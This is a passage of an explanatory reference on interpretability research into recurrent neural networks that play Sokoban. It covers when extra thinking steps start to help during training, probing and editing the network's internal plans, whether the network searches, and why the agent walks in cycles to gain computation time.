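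If environment steps are the right measure, the two results are compatible. The Cambridge gain first became visible before 50 million steps, which suggests that FAR.AI's strong gain by 70 million may have begun well before then. The DRC(9,1) that Bush and colleagues trained for only 100 million steps adds some support, since it already gained about as much from extra thinking steps as FAR.AI's finished network. The DRC(1,9) gained much less after the same amount of training, so the timing can also depend heavily on the network's shape.

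### Which differences could move the date

Several differences in the set-ups could change when in training extra thinking steps start to help, in some cases by more than the gap between 50 and 70 million steps. The two groups overlap, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is also an author of the Cambridge paper, but they trained their networks separately and with different settings.

The input format probably matters a little. The Cambridge agent's input marks the state of each square directly, while FAR.AI's agent has to work it out from the three numbers in a coloured pixel. FAR.AI's encoder has two convolutional layers with no nonlinearity between them, so it can only add and scale these numbers, and the recurrent layers have to learn to tell some of the states apart. The Cambridge network doesn't have to learn this and might start using its memory for planning somewhat sooner. But FAR.AI's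 input has a fixed colour for each type of square, so a network should learn to read it quickly compared with the tens of millions of steps at issue.

A setting called λ ("lambda") could matter more. It determines how much the training target for each position depends on rewards that the agent actually received later, as opposed to the value head's own prediction. FAR.AI set it to 0.5 and the Cambridge group to 0.97. Both groups also discount the future by a factor of 0.97 per step. An outcome that differs from the prediction k moves later then influences the target with a weight of roughly

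(0.97 × λ)ᵏ

which, for an outcome five moves away, is about 0.03 in FAR.AI's run and 0.74 in the Cambridge run (calculated). In Sokoban, a bad push often causes a failure many moves later. With the higher setting, news of that failure reaches the target for the bad push directly. With the lower one, the value head has to learn it step by step, backwards from the failure. One might therefore expect the Cambridge agent to learn sooner that early pushes matter, and with that to have more use for time before the first push. The higher setting also makes the targets noisier, however, which can slow learning, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

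Because the Cambridge agent can stay in place, repeated images at the start of a test are more familiar to it than to FAR.AI's agent. That alone might make it benefit from extra steps earlier in training. But it also loses much less reward by waiting, so if it learned early to take the time it needed, extra steps added by an experimenter would help it less.

The number of thinking steps could also make the benefit appear to start earlier or later in training. FAR.AI's eight steps give the network 24 extra ticks, and the Cambridge group's five give it 15. Early in training, a network that refines its plans slowly may improve after 24 ticks but not after 15. A network whose memory becomes disordered after many repeated pictures may improve after 15 ticks but do worse after 24. FAR.AI's separate curves for other numbers of steps could distinguish these cases, but the group uses the eight-step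 curve to date the start of the benefit.

The training code seems to considerably affect how well a network learns. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a DRC(3,3) that Stephen Chung and colleagues trained as a baseline for a different method. It had the same design as the network of Guez and colleagues, but it learned considerably more slowly and reached a lower final performance. Taufeeque and colleagues also mention that PPO, another common training algorithm, gave a substantially lower solve rate than IMPALA in preliminary experiments. If learning speed can vary this much for the same network, the point in training at which extra thinking steps start to help probably varies too.

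### Why the start of the gain is hard to define

Even in a single run, the solve rate is a poor way to tell when extra steps start to help. An agent solves a level only if it gets all four boxes onto targets. If an agent early in training uses extra steps to handle one box better but mishandles another, it still fails the level, and the solve rate doesn't reflect the improvement.

A simple model, made up for this reference, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent succeeds with each of the four boxes independently with probability q, so that it solves a share q⁴ of the levels, and waiting always raises q by two percentage points. When q is 30%, waiting raises the share of levels solved from 0.8% to 1.0%, a gain of 0.2 points. The gain is 1.8 points when q is 60%, and 6.0 points when q is 90%, from 65.6% to 71.6%. The thinking gain grows about 25-fold even though the benefit for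 each box stays the same. In real Sokoban the boxes interfere with one another, so the numbers would differ, but a gain that seems to start during training could still come from a benefit that was there much earlier.

The model also shows why a gain of zero at the start of training is weak evidence that waiting has no effect. A network that solves almost no levels cannot solve many fewer, so the gain cannot be very negative even if waiting badly disrupts the network. The gain can be large and positive only if the network is already close to solving many levels. Measuring how many boxes the agent places, or how much reward it earns, would reveal smaller changes, though the reward would also depend on the step penalty.

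The choice of test levels also affects when extra thinking steps start to help. Both groups used medium levels, which Guez and colleagues had chosen because a small DRC failed to solve them. FAR.AI's network was about as good as that DRC at easy levels after 100 million training steps. Before then, it presumably couldn't solve most medium levels, with or without extra thinking steps.

On the unfiltered levels, an agent would succeed more often early in training, and a benefit from waiting might become visible sooner. There would soon be little room for improvement, though, because at 100 million steps the agent already solved all but 4.6% of them. The gain would probably become visible later on hard levels, since even the fully trained network solves only 42.8% of those. Taufeeque and colleagues note that easy levels are over-represented in the training set, so testing on the unfiltered levels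 would show how waiting affects the kind of puzzle the agent trains on. Neither group reports a thinking-gain curve for the unfiltered levels.

The answer depends as much on the threshold as on the test set. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain rises in a straight line from zero at 10 million steps of training to five points at 70 million. Near the start, extra thinking steps let the agent solve about 2% of levels it would otherwise fail, but make it fail 1% it would otherwise solve, and these rates determine the measurement error. Four reasonable rules for deciding when extra steps start to help would then give four different points in training.

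| Rule for dating the start | Gain needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The gain stands out from zero in a test on 50,000 levels | 0.15 points | 12 million steps |
| The gain stands out from zero in a test on 1,000 levels | 1.1 points | 23 million steps |
| The gain reaches half its full size | 2.5 points | 40 million steps |
| The gain reaches 90% of its full size | 4.5 points | 64 million steps |

FAR.AI reported that the gain was strong by 70 million steps, which is closest to the last rule. The Cambridge group described when the agent "begins" to benefit, which is closer to the second. Two groups could therefore report starting points 40 million steps apart for networks that developed identically.

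Testing many checkpoints also makes false positives more likely under the rules that look for the first gain above zero. Each checkpoint without a real gain has a 2.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. Over ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 22% if the errors are independent. A safer rule would require a gain at several checkpoints in a row. With checkpoints a million steps apart, as in the Cambridge run, this would delay the estimated start of the benefit by only a few million steps.

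### How many networks stand behind each curve

Each of the dates comes from a single trained network. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues show how widely ordinary solve rates varied across FAR.AI's five networks during training, but they show curves with thinking steps only for the network they chose for their main analysis. If they chose a network that had learned well, extra steps may have started to help it earlier than is usual for a DRC(3,3). The five random starts in the Cambridge paper are for the probes, and the agent was trained only once.

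The oscillations in FAR.AI's training runs make the date even less certain. They partly cancel out in the thinking gain, because the same copy of the network plays both with and without waiting, but the size of the gain still depends on how many levels are within the network's reach. In an unstable run, the gain could pass a given threshold, fall below it and pass it again several million steps later. The date would then depend on whether one counts the first crossing or the last.

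## Does the gain appear when the network starts to form plans?

In the Cambridge group's run, the thinking gain appeared early in training, during the same period when plans became readable from the network's memory. Checkpoints with more readable plans also tended to solve more additional levels when given extra thinking steps. This fits the idea that extra steps help because the network uses them to work on a plan. But almost everything about a network improves early in training, so the match in timing is weak evidence that one change caused the other. Experiments in which researchers edited the plan directly provide stronger evidence, but they used only fully trained networks.

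### How to read a plan from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about every square of the board. The "agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The "box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means the event will not happen again in the episode.

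The correct labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers can fill them in only after the episode ends. If the agent pushes a box to the right off a square at move 12, that square has the label "right" from the start of the level until that move. The label then changes to the direction of the next push from that square, or to "never" if there isn't one. The push labels for a whole board form a map of routes, with arrows from each box to a target. If the network's memory contains these labels before the agent moves, it contains something that can reasonably be called a plan.

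To find out whether it does, the group trained probes. A probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds for a square, written g, and computes a score for each of the five values k:

score(k) = w(k) · g

The probe learns only the weights w(k), and it predicts the value with the highest score. With 5 × 32 = 160 weights, it can do very little computing of its own, so if it predicts well, the information must already be in that square's memory in a simple form. The group trained its probes on 3,000 episodes played by the finished agent and tested them on 1,000 more, all on unfiltered levels.

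Accuracy would be a misleading measure, because the agent never visits most squares again and pushes boxes off even fewer. The group used the macro F1 score instead. For each value, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are right, and recall is the share of the squares with that value that the probe finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

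Macro F1 is the plain average of the five F1 scores, so the four rare directions count as much as "never". If 90% of squares have the label "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate, but its macro F1 is only about 0.19 because it scores zero on every direction.

The table gives the finished agent's macro F1, calculated here by averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues list for each value. The baseline probe receives the picture of the square instead of the network's memory.

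| Probe input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the square (baseline) | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1 memory | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 memory | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Probes that also received the eight surrounding squares scored slightly higher on the memory, reaching 0.90 and 0.94 on layer 3, while the baseline roughly doubled to 0.46 and 0.52. The group concludes that the network stores each square's part of the plan mainly at that square.

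### Plans and the gain across checkpoints

Bush and colleagues then repeated the probing on the 50 early checkpoints described above, training new probes for each one because the labels depend on how that checkpoint plays. The probe scores rose mostly early in training, but at 50 million steps they were still somewhat below those of the finished agent. The group takes this as a sign that the plans kept improving slightly until the end of the run. Part of the difference could come from the checkpoint probes, which the group trained on only 1,000 episodes each, but a probe has just 160 weights, so the effect is probably small.

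The strong correlation between these scores and the gain comes from a plot that uses the layer 3 probes. Bush and colleagues give no correlation coefficient.

An appendix shows the same relation for layers 1 and 2. This is a useful check that the result does not depend on the choice of layer, but it adds little independent evidence. Every plot uses the same 50 measurements of extra levels solved, and the layers pass their outputs to one another at every tick, so their plans are unlikely to develop separately.

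### When waiting starts to improve the plan

A network could store a plan and still make no use of extra thinking steps. A more direct test is whether its plan improves during those steps.

The gain appears in the finished agent, where the macro F1 for both the agent's own path and the box pushes rose in all three layers over the 15 ticks of the wait described above. Bush and colleagues plot the rise but give no values.

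A rising score means that the decoded plan better matches what the agent later does, not that the plan is better. An agent that chose a route that could not solve the level and then followed it would also score well. Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI also measured the plan without reference to later moves. They followed the predicted pushes outwards from each box and added up the lengths of these chains. As the network took more thinking steps, the chains grew longer and more squares had a predicted push. The plan therefore covers more of the board after the extra steps, and the solve rate also rises.

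To find when the agent learns to refine its plans during thinking steps, the Cambridge group repeated the waiting test on its checkpoints. For each checkpoint, it subtracted the macro F1 after the first tick from the macro F1 after the fifteenth. The group reports that the ability emerges "early on in training", but doesn't name a step. It also plotted this improvement against the number of extra levels solved. Checkpoints that improved their plans more while waiting also gained more levels, so the group thinks the two abilities begin at about the same stage.

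Subtracting the score at the first tick from the score at the fifteenth is an imperfect measure of what waiting adds. An agent that moves at once still runs three ticks before its first move, so any improvement between the first and third ticks happens without thinking steps. A checkpoint could score well on this measure even if ticks four to fifteen contributed nothing. The group also trained its probes on the memory after the last tick of each step. Unlike the fifteenth tick, the first is not the last of its step, which could lower its score and exaggerate the improvement. Comparing the third tick with the fifteenth would avoid both problems. For the finished agent, the whole curve is available, and the group describes a score that keeps improving over the ticks. For the checkpoints, it reports only the difference between the first and fifteenth ticks.

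### Why the correlation cannot show a cause

The probe score, the solve rate and the gain all rise during the first 50 million steps. Any two quantities that rise together over time will correlate strongly, whether or not they are connected. For example, if the probe score grew in proportion to the number of training steps and the gain in proportion to the square of that number, their correlation over 50 evenly spaced checkpoints would be 0.97 (calculated).

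Resolving this requires comparing checkpoints that differ in their plans but not in their age or general skill. Bush and colleagues report no such comparison. It would be difficult within a single run, because neighbouring checkpoints differ little in their plans, and with 1,000 test levels the measured gain of each could easily be off by a point.

The probe score also partly measures skill, because the labels come from the agent's own play. Early in training, a network that wanders until time runs out takes a path that could not be predicted from any memory state. As its play becomes more purposeful, its path becomes easier to predict, so the probe score rises even if the network stores its plans no better than before. Skill may therefore raise the probe score directly. It may also raise the gain, since a network that can nearly solve a level is best placed to benefit from a few extra thinking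 steps.

A readable plan does not guarantee a gain from extra thinking steps. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory and so cannot benefit from seeing the same picture again, and in the DRC(1,9), which solved only 0.8% more medium levels after waiting. To gain from waiting, a network also needs a way to carry the plan from one step to the next, and the plan must have room to improve.

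The gain and the plans appear at about the same time, which is some evidence that planning explains the gain. If early checkpoints had gained several points from waiting while the probes found no plan, or while the plan stayed the same during the wait, that explanation would have been seriously weakened. But other explanations, such as a general rise in skill, predict the same pattern.

### What editing the plan adds

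An experimenter who changes the plan and watches what the agent does can test cause and effect directly. Bush and colleagues did this with the probe's own weights. To make the network's memory represent a square as having the value k, they added the weights for k to the 32 numbers that the cell state holds for the square:

g′ = g + w(k)

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, then rotated and mirrored them to make 200. They made another 200 in which the agent could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the shorter option. The researchers wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route and a single arrow onto the start of the long one, and counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

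| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path: probe weights | Agent takes the long path: random weights | Box takes the long route: probe weights | Box takes the long route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results show that almost any strong disturbance on the short path sometimes sends the agent the other way. These results also varied widely among the five sets of random weights, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Still, the probe weights did much better in every layer, so the agent's behaviour depends on the plan that the probes decode.

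Another experiment in the same paper bears directly on the thinking gain. It used 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target closes the corridor and loses the level. The fully trained agent solved none of these levels when it moved immediately, but it solved the vast majority after thinking steps. The researchers then gave it no time to think and instead wrote one or two arrows into its memory. The arrows marked the step into the corridor, a push that would clear the entrance, or both. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels that it had failed when it moved immediately, as it did after thinking steps.

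The effect of an arrow depended on the layer. In layer 2, an arrow for the agent's step into the corridor worked very well, but an arrow for the box did no better than random weights. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the step arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, the network detects the conflict between blocking the corridor and entering it, and that afterwards it only adjusts the box routes.

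This is the most direct link between plans and the gain, because a corrected plan was enough for the network to solve such levels without extra time. But the researchers supplied the plan themselves, so the result doesn't show that waiting helps only by correcting the plan. Testing that would require preventing the plan from changing during the wait and checking whether the gain disappears.

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the memory of FAR.AI's network at every step on ordinary medium levels and checked whether the agent followed the altered plan. Edits to the box directions worked in 43.7% of cases, or 77.8% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The agent generally did not make pushes that would obviously have ruined the level. Edits to the agent's own path worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if any alternative direction counted.

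The low figures for the agent's path do not necessarily contradict the Cambridge result, because the tests differ. In the Cambridge levels, the agent had a free choice between two paths before it reached any box. On ordinary levels, it spends much of its time pushing boxes, during which the box plan determines where it walks. Taufeeque and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from small test levels, where the agent's path plan took effect only when the box plan left the next move open.

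All these experiments used fully trained networks. Bush and colleagues did not repeat their edits at the checkpoints, so their results show that plans guide the agent at the end of training, but not when plans began to guide it. The network could have stored a readable plan for millions of training steps before its moves depended on it.

### Whether the network searches

An agent can have a plan without having searched for it. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, and a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates each by its predicted outcome and picks the best. We would expect a search algorithm to gain from extra thinking steps, but a rule of thumb that takes several passes to compute would also gain from them.

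FAR.AI's own assessments of the network have varied. Its researchers released the network in 2024 as a replication of a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that optimises for a goal. AI safety researchers worry that this goal may differ from the one used in training. In the second version of their Sokoban paper, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" a search algorithm, although they could not rule out rules of thumb that take several steps. In the third version, they reported with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly.

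The second version already contained the reason to doubt that the network searches. Its argument for search relied on behaviour, such as the larger benefit of thinking steps on difficult levels. Inside the network, the researchers found a plan that controls the agent, but they could not find several plans stored at the same time or anything that might choose between them. A probe that predicted the network's estimate of future reward worked well on the whole board, but its readings on single squares did not match the values of different plans. They considered this part of the work conclusive evidence for a plan and very little evidence for search.

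They also gave a weak argument against the rule-of-thumb explanation. If waiting helped only because information needs time to cross the board, the pool-and-inject connections, which span the whole board, should make most of the waiting unnecessary. The ResNet, which takes in a much larger area in each pass, should then also have had an advantage, but it played worse.

Bush and colleagues argue that the agent searches, based on the order in which its plans form. They decoded its planned box routes tick by tick in hand-made levels. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, until the pieces met. They call this parallelised bidirectional search. In one level, the first decoded route ran down a short corridor that the box would have blocked, and within a few ticks a longer route had replaced it. In another, the plan sent two boxes to the same target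 for three ticks. One of the boxes could reach only that target, and over the next two ticks the plan switched the other box to a different target.

The plans also adapted to boards that the agent had never seen in training. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed only in some levels. Plans formed even on boards with the agent removed, though some of these plans later faded.

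These examples make it hard to believe that the network only recalls stored responses. They are weaker evidence that it evaluates plans, because the researchers chose them to illustrate particular patterns, with five levels for each. The network may replace one plan with another because it evaluates them, but the same change could also happen if partial routes compete until the strongest remains.

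Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the weights of FAR.AI's finished network and found a similar process. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers sorted the 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 of them "path channels". A high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction.

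A plan in these channels starts as short pieces of path, which the weights that process the picture place next to boxes, the agent and targets. Small filters, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, then lengthen the pieces. One kind copies a high value to the next square in the same direction, and a weaker kind continues the path in a new direction, so the network turns mainly where it can't go straight on. At walls and targets, other weights add negative values that stop the extension. Because the kernels work forwards and backwards along a path, a negative value at a dead end also travels back along the route and erases it, so that another route can take its place.

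Channels for different directions also suppress one another at the same square. The researchers showed this in a level where a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but by the second step only one was. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The network therefore stores competing options and has a mechanism that picks between them, which the probes had not revealed.

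The researchers also tested how much the network relies on what the path channels carry over from earlier steps. They replaced their contents with what the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting from an empty memory. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Most of the useful memory is therefore in the plan, which supports the view that extra steps help by extending the plan, although the experiment did not measure the gain from extra steps.

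On this basis, *Interpreting learned search* claims to have shown that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. That claim is debatable because the mechanism differs from textbook search. The network plans for each box separately and has no single representation of the positions that would result from a whole plan. The strength of a path doesn't reflect its length, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. The network tends to choose shorter routes only because they connect to the target sooner. The researchers could not label 21 of the channels, some of which seem to matter on harder levels.

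The same four researchers are more cautious in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026). Its abstract describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and part of a learned model of how moves change the board. It doesn't mention mesa-optimizers or a learned value function, which was in the title of the 2025 paper.

The remaining disagreement is largely about definitions. Under FAR.AI's strict definition, a search algorithm compares whole plans by their outcomes, whereas this network compares pieces of routes by signal strength. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting consequences and act on them. The network meets this definition more easily, because its kernels take account of walls and dead ends. The kernels also explain why extra thinking steps help, but this does not settle the disagreement. Each 3-by-3 filter can lengthen a route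 by only one square at a time, so a long route needs more ticks than a short one. This fits FAR.AI's finding that levels needing more thinking had longer solutions, and the Cambridge group's finding that longer corridors took more thinking steps.

### Whether lookahead builds up gradually

The checkpoint results show that plans, their improvement during a wait and the gain all emerge early in the Cambridge run. The kernels suggest that the network first learns to plan a few squares ahead and then slowly extends its reach. The checkpoint results are compatible with this but don't test it, because they don't show how far ahead the plans reached at each checkpoint.

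Macro F1 does not separate near pushes from distant ones, because it pools all squares. It rises whether the network predicts the next three pushes more reliably or starts to predict pushes 30 moves away. The improvement over 15 ticks has the same limitation. The corridor levels would separate the two cases, because their length sets how far ahead the agent must plan, but the group's checkpoint experiments do not include them.

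The number of extra levels solved is no better a measure of how far an agent plans ahead. An agent can solve more levels after waiting because it plans further ahead, or because it has become good enough at walking and pushing to carry out plans it could already form.

The gain could start suddenly even if the underlying change were gradual. In a toy model made up for this reference, a kernel passes a fixed share of a path's strength to the next square, and the path influences the agent's moves as long as at least 20% of its original strength remains.

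| Share passed on to the next square | Longest path that still influences the moves |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4 squares |
| 90% | 15 squares |
| 95% | 31 squares |

As the share rises from 70% to 90%, the reach nearly quadruples, and it doubles again from 90% to 95%. Training could therefore strengthen the kernel steadily for millions of steps while the agent's planning seemed to appear suddenly. The model leaves out the real network's gates and competing channels, so these numbers illustrate only the shape of the effect.

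*Interpreting learned search* covers only the finished network, after 2 billion steps. The evidence about when plans appear therefore comes from the Cambridge run, while the evidence about how the network builds them comes mostly from FAR.AI's. Repeating FAR.AI's weight analysis on copies of a network saved early in training could show whether the kernels strengthened steadily or in a jump.

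## How does the gain change after its early rise, and why does it fade on easier levels?

After its early rise, the thinking gain in FAR.AI's run grew slightly until about 200 million environment steps, a tenth of the way through training. It then declined slowly on medium levels. Versions of the FAR.AI paper differ on whether the gain on hard levels held steady or kept growing.

The researchers offer two explanations for the decline. The network may have learned better rules of thumb, so fewer medium levels require extra thinking. It may also have learned to gain time by walking in circles before it pushes a box. The finished agent does walk in circles, and several experiments suggest that this gives it useful computing time. But the researchers don't report when in training the habit developed, so we can't tell from their results how much of the decline it explains.

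### The split between medium and hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues plot the gain from eight thinking steps separately for the two sets of levels. They don't give the values behind these curves, so readers must estimate the height of the peak and the size of the decline from the plot.

The group's descriptions of the gain on hard levels differ. In 2024, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote that it strengthened. In the May 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues write that it stabilises after about 200 million steps, but their plot caption still describes a gain that "increases for the hard levels (red) but decreases for medium levels (blue)".

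These statements may be compatible. The caption's starting point is 70 million steps, and a curve that climbs until 200 million steps and then stays flat is still higher than it was at 70 million. But the 2024 sentence reads more naturally as describing growth through the rest of the run, which the 2025 text contradicts. The 2025 text is the better guide to the last nine tenths of training because only it separates what happened before and after 200 million steps.

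Noise could also explain why the researchers described the hard curve in different ways. With 3,332 hard levels, two checkpoints must differ by about 1.4 points to be distinguishable from chance, so a one-point rise between 200 million and 2 billion steps would look much like a noisy flat line. The decline on medium levels is more certain because, with 50,000 levels, a difference of 0.4 points is enough.

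The fixed number of thinking steps probably did not cause the decline. Eight steps is close to the best number for the finished network, so if the curve understates the gain anywhere, it does so earlier in training, which would make the true decline larger than the plotted one.

The gain from extra steps shrank on medium levels but not on hard ones, which also narrows down the possible causes. If the network had become worse at handling repeated pictures, the gain should have fallen on hard levels too. One possible cause is that the agent still fails fewer and fewer medium levels, which the next section discusses. The two explanations from FAR.AI concern what the network learned.

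### Better heuristics

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learns better heuristics as training continues, so fewer medium levels need extra thinking. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives a good answer quickly without working through the consequences. For example, a Sokoban player might learn to clear a corridor before filling the target at its entrance. The player would then avoid blocking the corridor without tracing every later push. Hard levels would still need extra thinking, because rules that work on most levels fail more often there.

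Better heuristics could improve planning rather than replace it. If training improved the short path segments the network builds its plans from, or the order in which it extends them, the plan could be good enough after the usual three ticks. Adding 24 more ticks would then mostly refine a plan that already works.

The rise in the solve rate on medium levels without thinking steps fits this account. The network must have learned to solve many previously failed levels without thinking steps, presumably including some that it could once solve only after waiting. But learning to pace would produce the same rise. To tell the difference, one would have to look at how the agent solves the levels it used to fail.

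### How the agent paces

Taufeeque and colleagues define a cycle as a sequence of moves that starts and ends in the same game state. For example, the agent may leave a square and return to it with every box in its original position. The agent loses 0.1 points per move, so a cycle seems to lower its score for no benefit.

But each move gives the network three more ticks, just as a thinking step does, so its hidden state has changed by the time the agent returns to where it started. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the memoryless ResNet cannot pace. If it always took its highest-rated move, it would repeat the same loop until time ran out.

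The researchers found 13,702 cycles when the finished agent played medium levels, and most of these cycles started within the first five steps. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 conference, gives a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority of cycles begin much later. If the count covers all 50,000 validation levels, there is about one cycle for every 3.6 levels, and at least 73% of levels have none (calculated).

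The early start makes sense if the agent is delaying moves it cannot undo, because at the beginning of a level its plan is least complete and it has not yet made an irreversible mistake. But a network that is only confused by a new board could also start early, so the researchers tested whether thinking steps can take the place of cycles.

In the first experiment, the agent received thinking steps at the start of each level. With six of them, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. The agent had already done the extra computation, so it usually no longer walked in a circle.

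They then replaced individual cycles by stopping the agent just before it began a cycle of N moves, giving it N thinking steps in the same place, and letting it continue. In FAR.AI's summary for general readers, Taufeeque and colleagues report that 82.39% of cycles disappeared. In at least 60% of levels, the agent also passed through exactly the same states as before for at least 30 steps after the replaced cycle, which is as long as a typical solution. In those cases, the cycle had only given the agent more time to think.

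In the remaining levels, up to 40% of the total, the agent's path changed within 30 steps. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as handling the same boxes in a different order. In other levels, the moves themselves may have mattered, because an agent that walks around sees the player in different squares, and its hidden state after four different images differs from its hidden state after four copies of one image.

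The researchers also measured whether the plan improves during cycles. The F1 score of their probe for box pushes rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and by 0.84 points per step outside them. This is about 1.67 times as fast, which the researchers describe as plans changing 60% faster. They took the steps outside cycles from the same moments in other levels, so the difference is not just because plans improve fastest at the start.

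However, two other effects could make plans seem to improve faster during cycles than they would on the same level without one. The agent probably paces more on levels where its first plan is poor, and a poor plan has more room to improve. The agent also touches no boxes while it paces, so the correct answers for the probe stay the same from step to step. Outside cycles, every push changes some of those answers, and the network has to keep up with the changes.

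### Whether thinking steps save moves

If thinking steps replace pacing, the agent should also finish some levels in fewer moves. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the reward on each medium level with and without six thinking steps. Every solved level earns 14 points before step penalties, so a higher reward on a solved level means a shorter solution.

| Levels solved both with and without thinking steps | Share of all medium levels | Share of levels solved both ways (calculated) |
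|---|---|---|
| Fewer moves after thinking | 18.98% | 25.5% |
| Same number of moves | 50.16% | 67.4% |
| More moves after thinking | 5.26% | 7.1% |

Thinking shortened the solution on about a quarter of these levels and lengthened it on 7%. This supports the idea that the agent would otherwise pace, using extra moves to gain time. Some of the shortening may come from better plans rather than less pacing.

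Pacing could make the thinking gain fade because the gain counts only solved levels. Suppose a network at 200 million steps fails a level when it moves at once but solves it after waiting through the experimenter's extra steps. If it later learns to walk in a circle first, it solves the level without those steps, and the level no longer adds to the gain.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the smaller DRC(1,1) network also paces, moving in cycles at the start of levels, and that more than 60% of its cycles disappear when it gets thinking steps.

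### Cycles that are not useful pacing

Some cycles have other causes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level with one box next to its target and two equally good paths to the box. The agent walked three moves along the right-hand path, returned to the start and took the left-hand one. When the researchers wrote one of the two paths into the agent's memory at the first step, it committed to that path. The agent already had two solutions and circled because neither was clearly stronger, not because it needed more time to find one.

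In another level, from the medium training set, the agent pushed one box onto a target, pushed it off again to make room for a second box, and repeated this indefinitely, although there were other targets to fill. The researchers report that this behavior is rare and compare it to Sussman's anomaly, a known weakness of older planning programs that work on each subgoal separately. A simple search for repeated game states would also count these loops as cycles.

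A count of cycles therefore includes useful delays, indecision and getting stuck. The thinking-step experiments partly separate these. Some of the quarter of early cycles that remain after six thinking steps may come from ties between paths, or from levels where six steps were not enough.

The network does not seem to store whether it is pacing. A probe trained to read from its memory whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0% on hard levels, excluding the first five steps of each level. A probe that always predicts a cycle scores 12.8%, which implies that the agent was in a cycle on about 7% of the steps tested (calculated). A more complex probe might find more, but the result suggests that the agent has no separate "pacing mode" that it enters on purpose. Pacing could instead happen whenever the plan is too weak to determine a push, and stop when the plan becomes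 strong enough.

Pacing need not be accidental, because training can favour a network that walks harmlessly while its plan is unfinished over one that pushes the nearest box, even if neither network has anything like a decision to wait. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the agent as seeking extra computation "when needed", which is a fair summary of its behaviour as long as "seeking" is not taken to imply a deliberate choice.

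### What a cycle costs

Pacing is worthwhile under FAR.AI's rewards only if it helps a lot. A rough calculation made for this reference estimates how much. Suppose the agent can solve a medium level in 50 moves, placing its boxes at moves 20, 30, 40 and 50. If it fails, suppose it places the first three boxes at the same times and then walks around until the time limit at move 120. With FAR.AI's discount of 3% per step, success is worth about 1 point at the start of the level and failure about −2 points, so solving the level instead of failing gains about 3 points.

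A four-move cycle at the start loses the agent nearly 0.4 points in step penalties and reduces the value of all later rewards by 11%. If the agent would otherwise have a 50% to 77% chance of solving the level, the cycle is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by about 12 to 16 percentage points.

The average gain from free thinking steps is well below that, so an agent that paced on every medium level would lose reward. Pacing increases reward only on levels where a delay helps a lot, so the agent would have to recognise those levels at least roughly. The figures above are consistent with this, since the agent paces on a minority of levels.

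The calculation also shows why pacing could reduce the thinking gain without removing it. On a level where waiting would raise the chance of success by five points, training gives the agent no reason to wait, because the extra steps count against it. The agent would still benefit there if an experimenter added thinking steps that did not count against it. The finished network's remaining gain of almost five points is therefore compatible with an agent that already paces whenever doing so increases its expected return.

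The numbers depend on when the boxes are assumed to reach their targets and on how badly the agent does when it fails. Success is worth more at the start of a shorter level because its rewards arrive sooner, but a mistake also has less time to matter. Over a wide range of assumptions, an agent whose thinking time reduces its own reward should use less of it than an experimenter provides for free.

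### A cheaper way to wait

To test whether the agent uses cycles to gain time, Taufeeque and colleagues added a "do nothing" action to the game and trained new networks for 800 million environment steps, with three random starts. The penalty for doing nothing was between 0.05 and 0.1 points, compared with 0.1 for a normal move.

Lowering the penalty for standing still should make the agent stand still instead of walking in circles if it circles to pass the time, but should make little difference if it circles because it misjudges where to go. The researchers found that as the penalty fell, standing still made up a larger share of the steps in cycles, while the total number of steps in cycles stayed the same. The agents thus replaced some of their pacing with standing still, which is the best evidence that they pace to delay.

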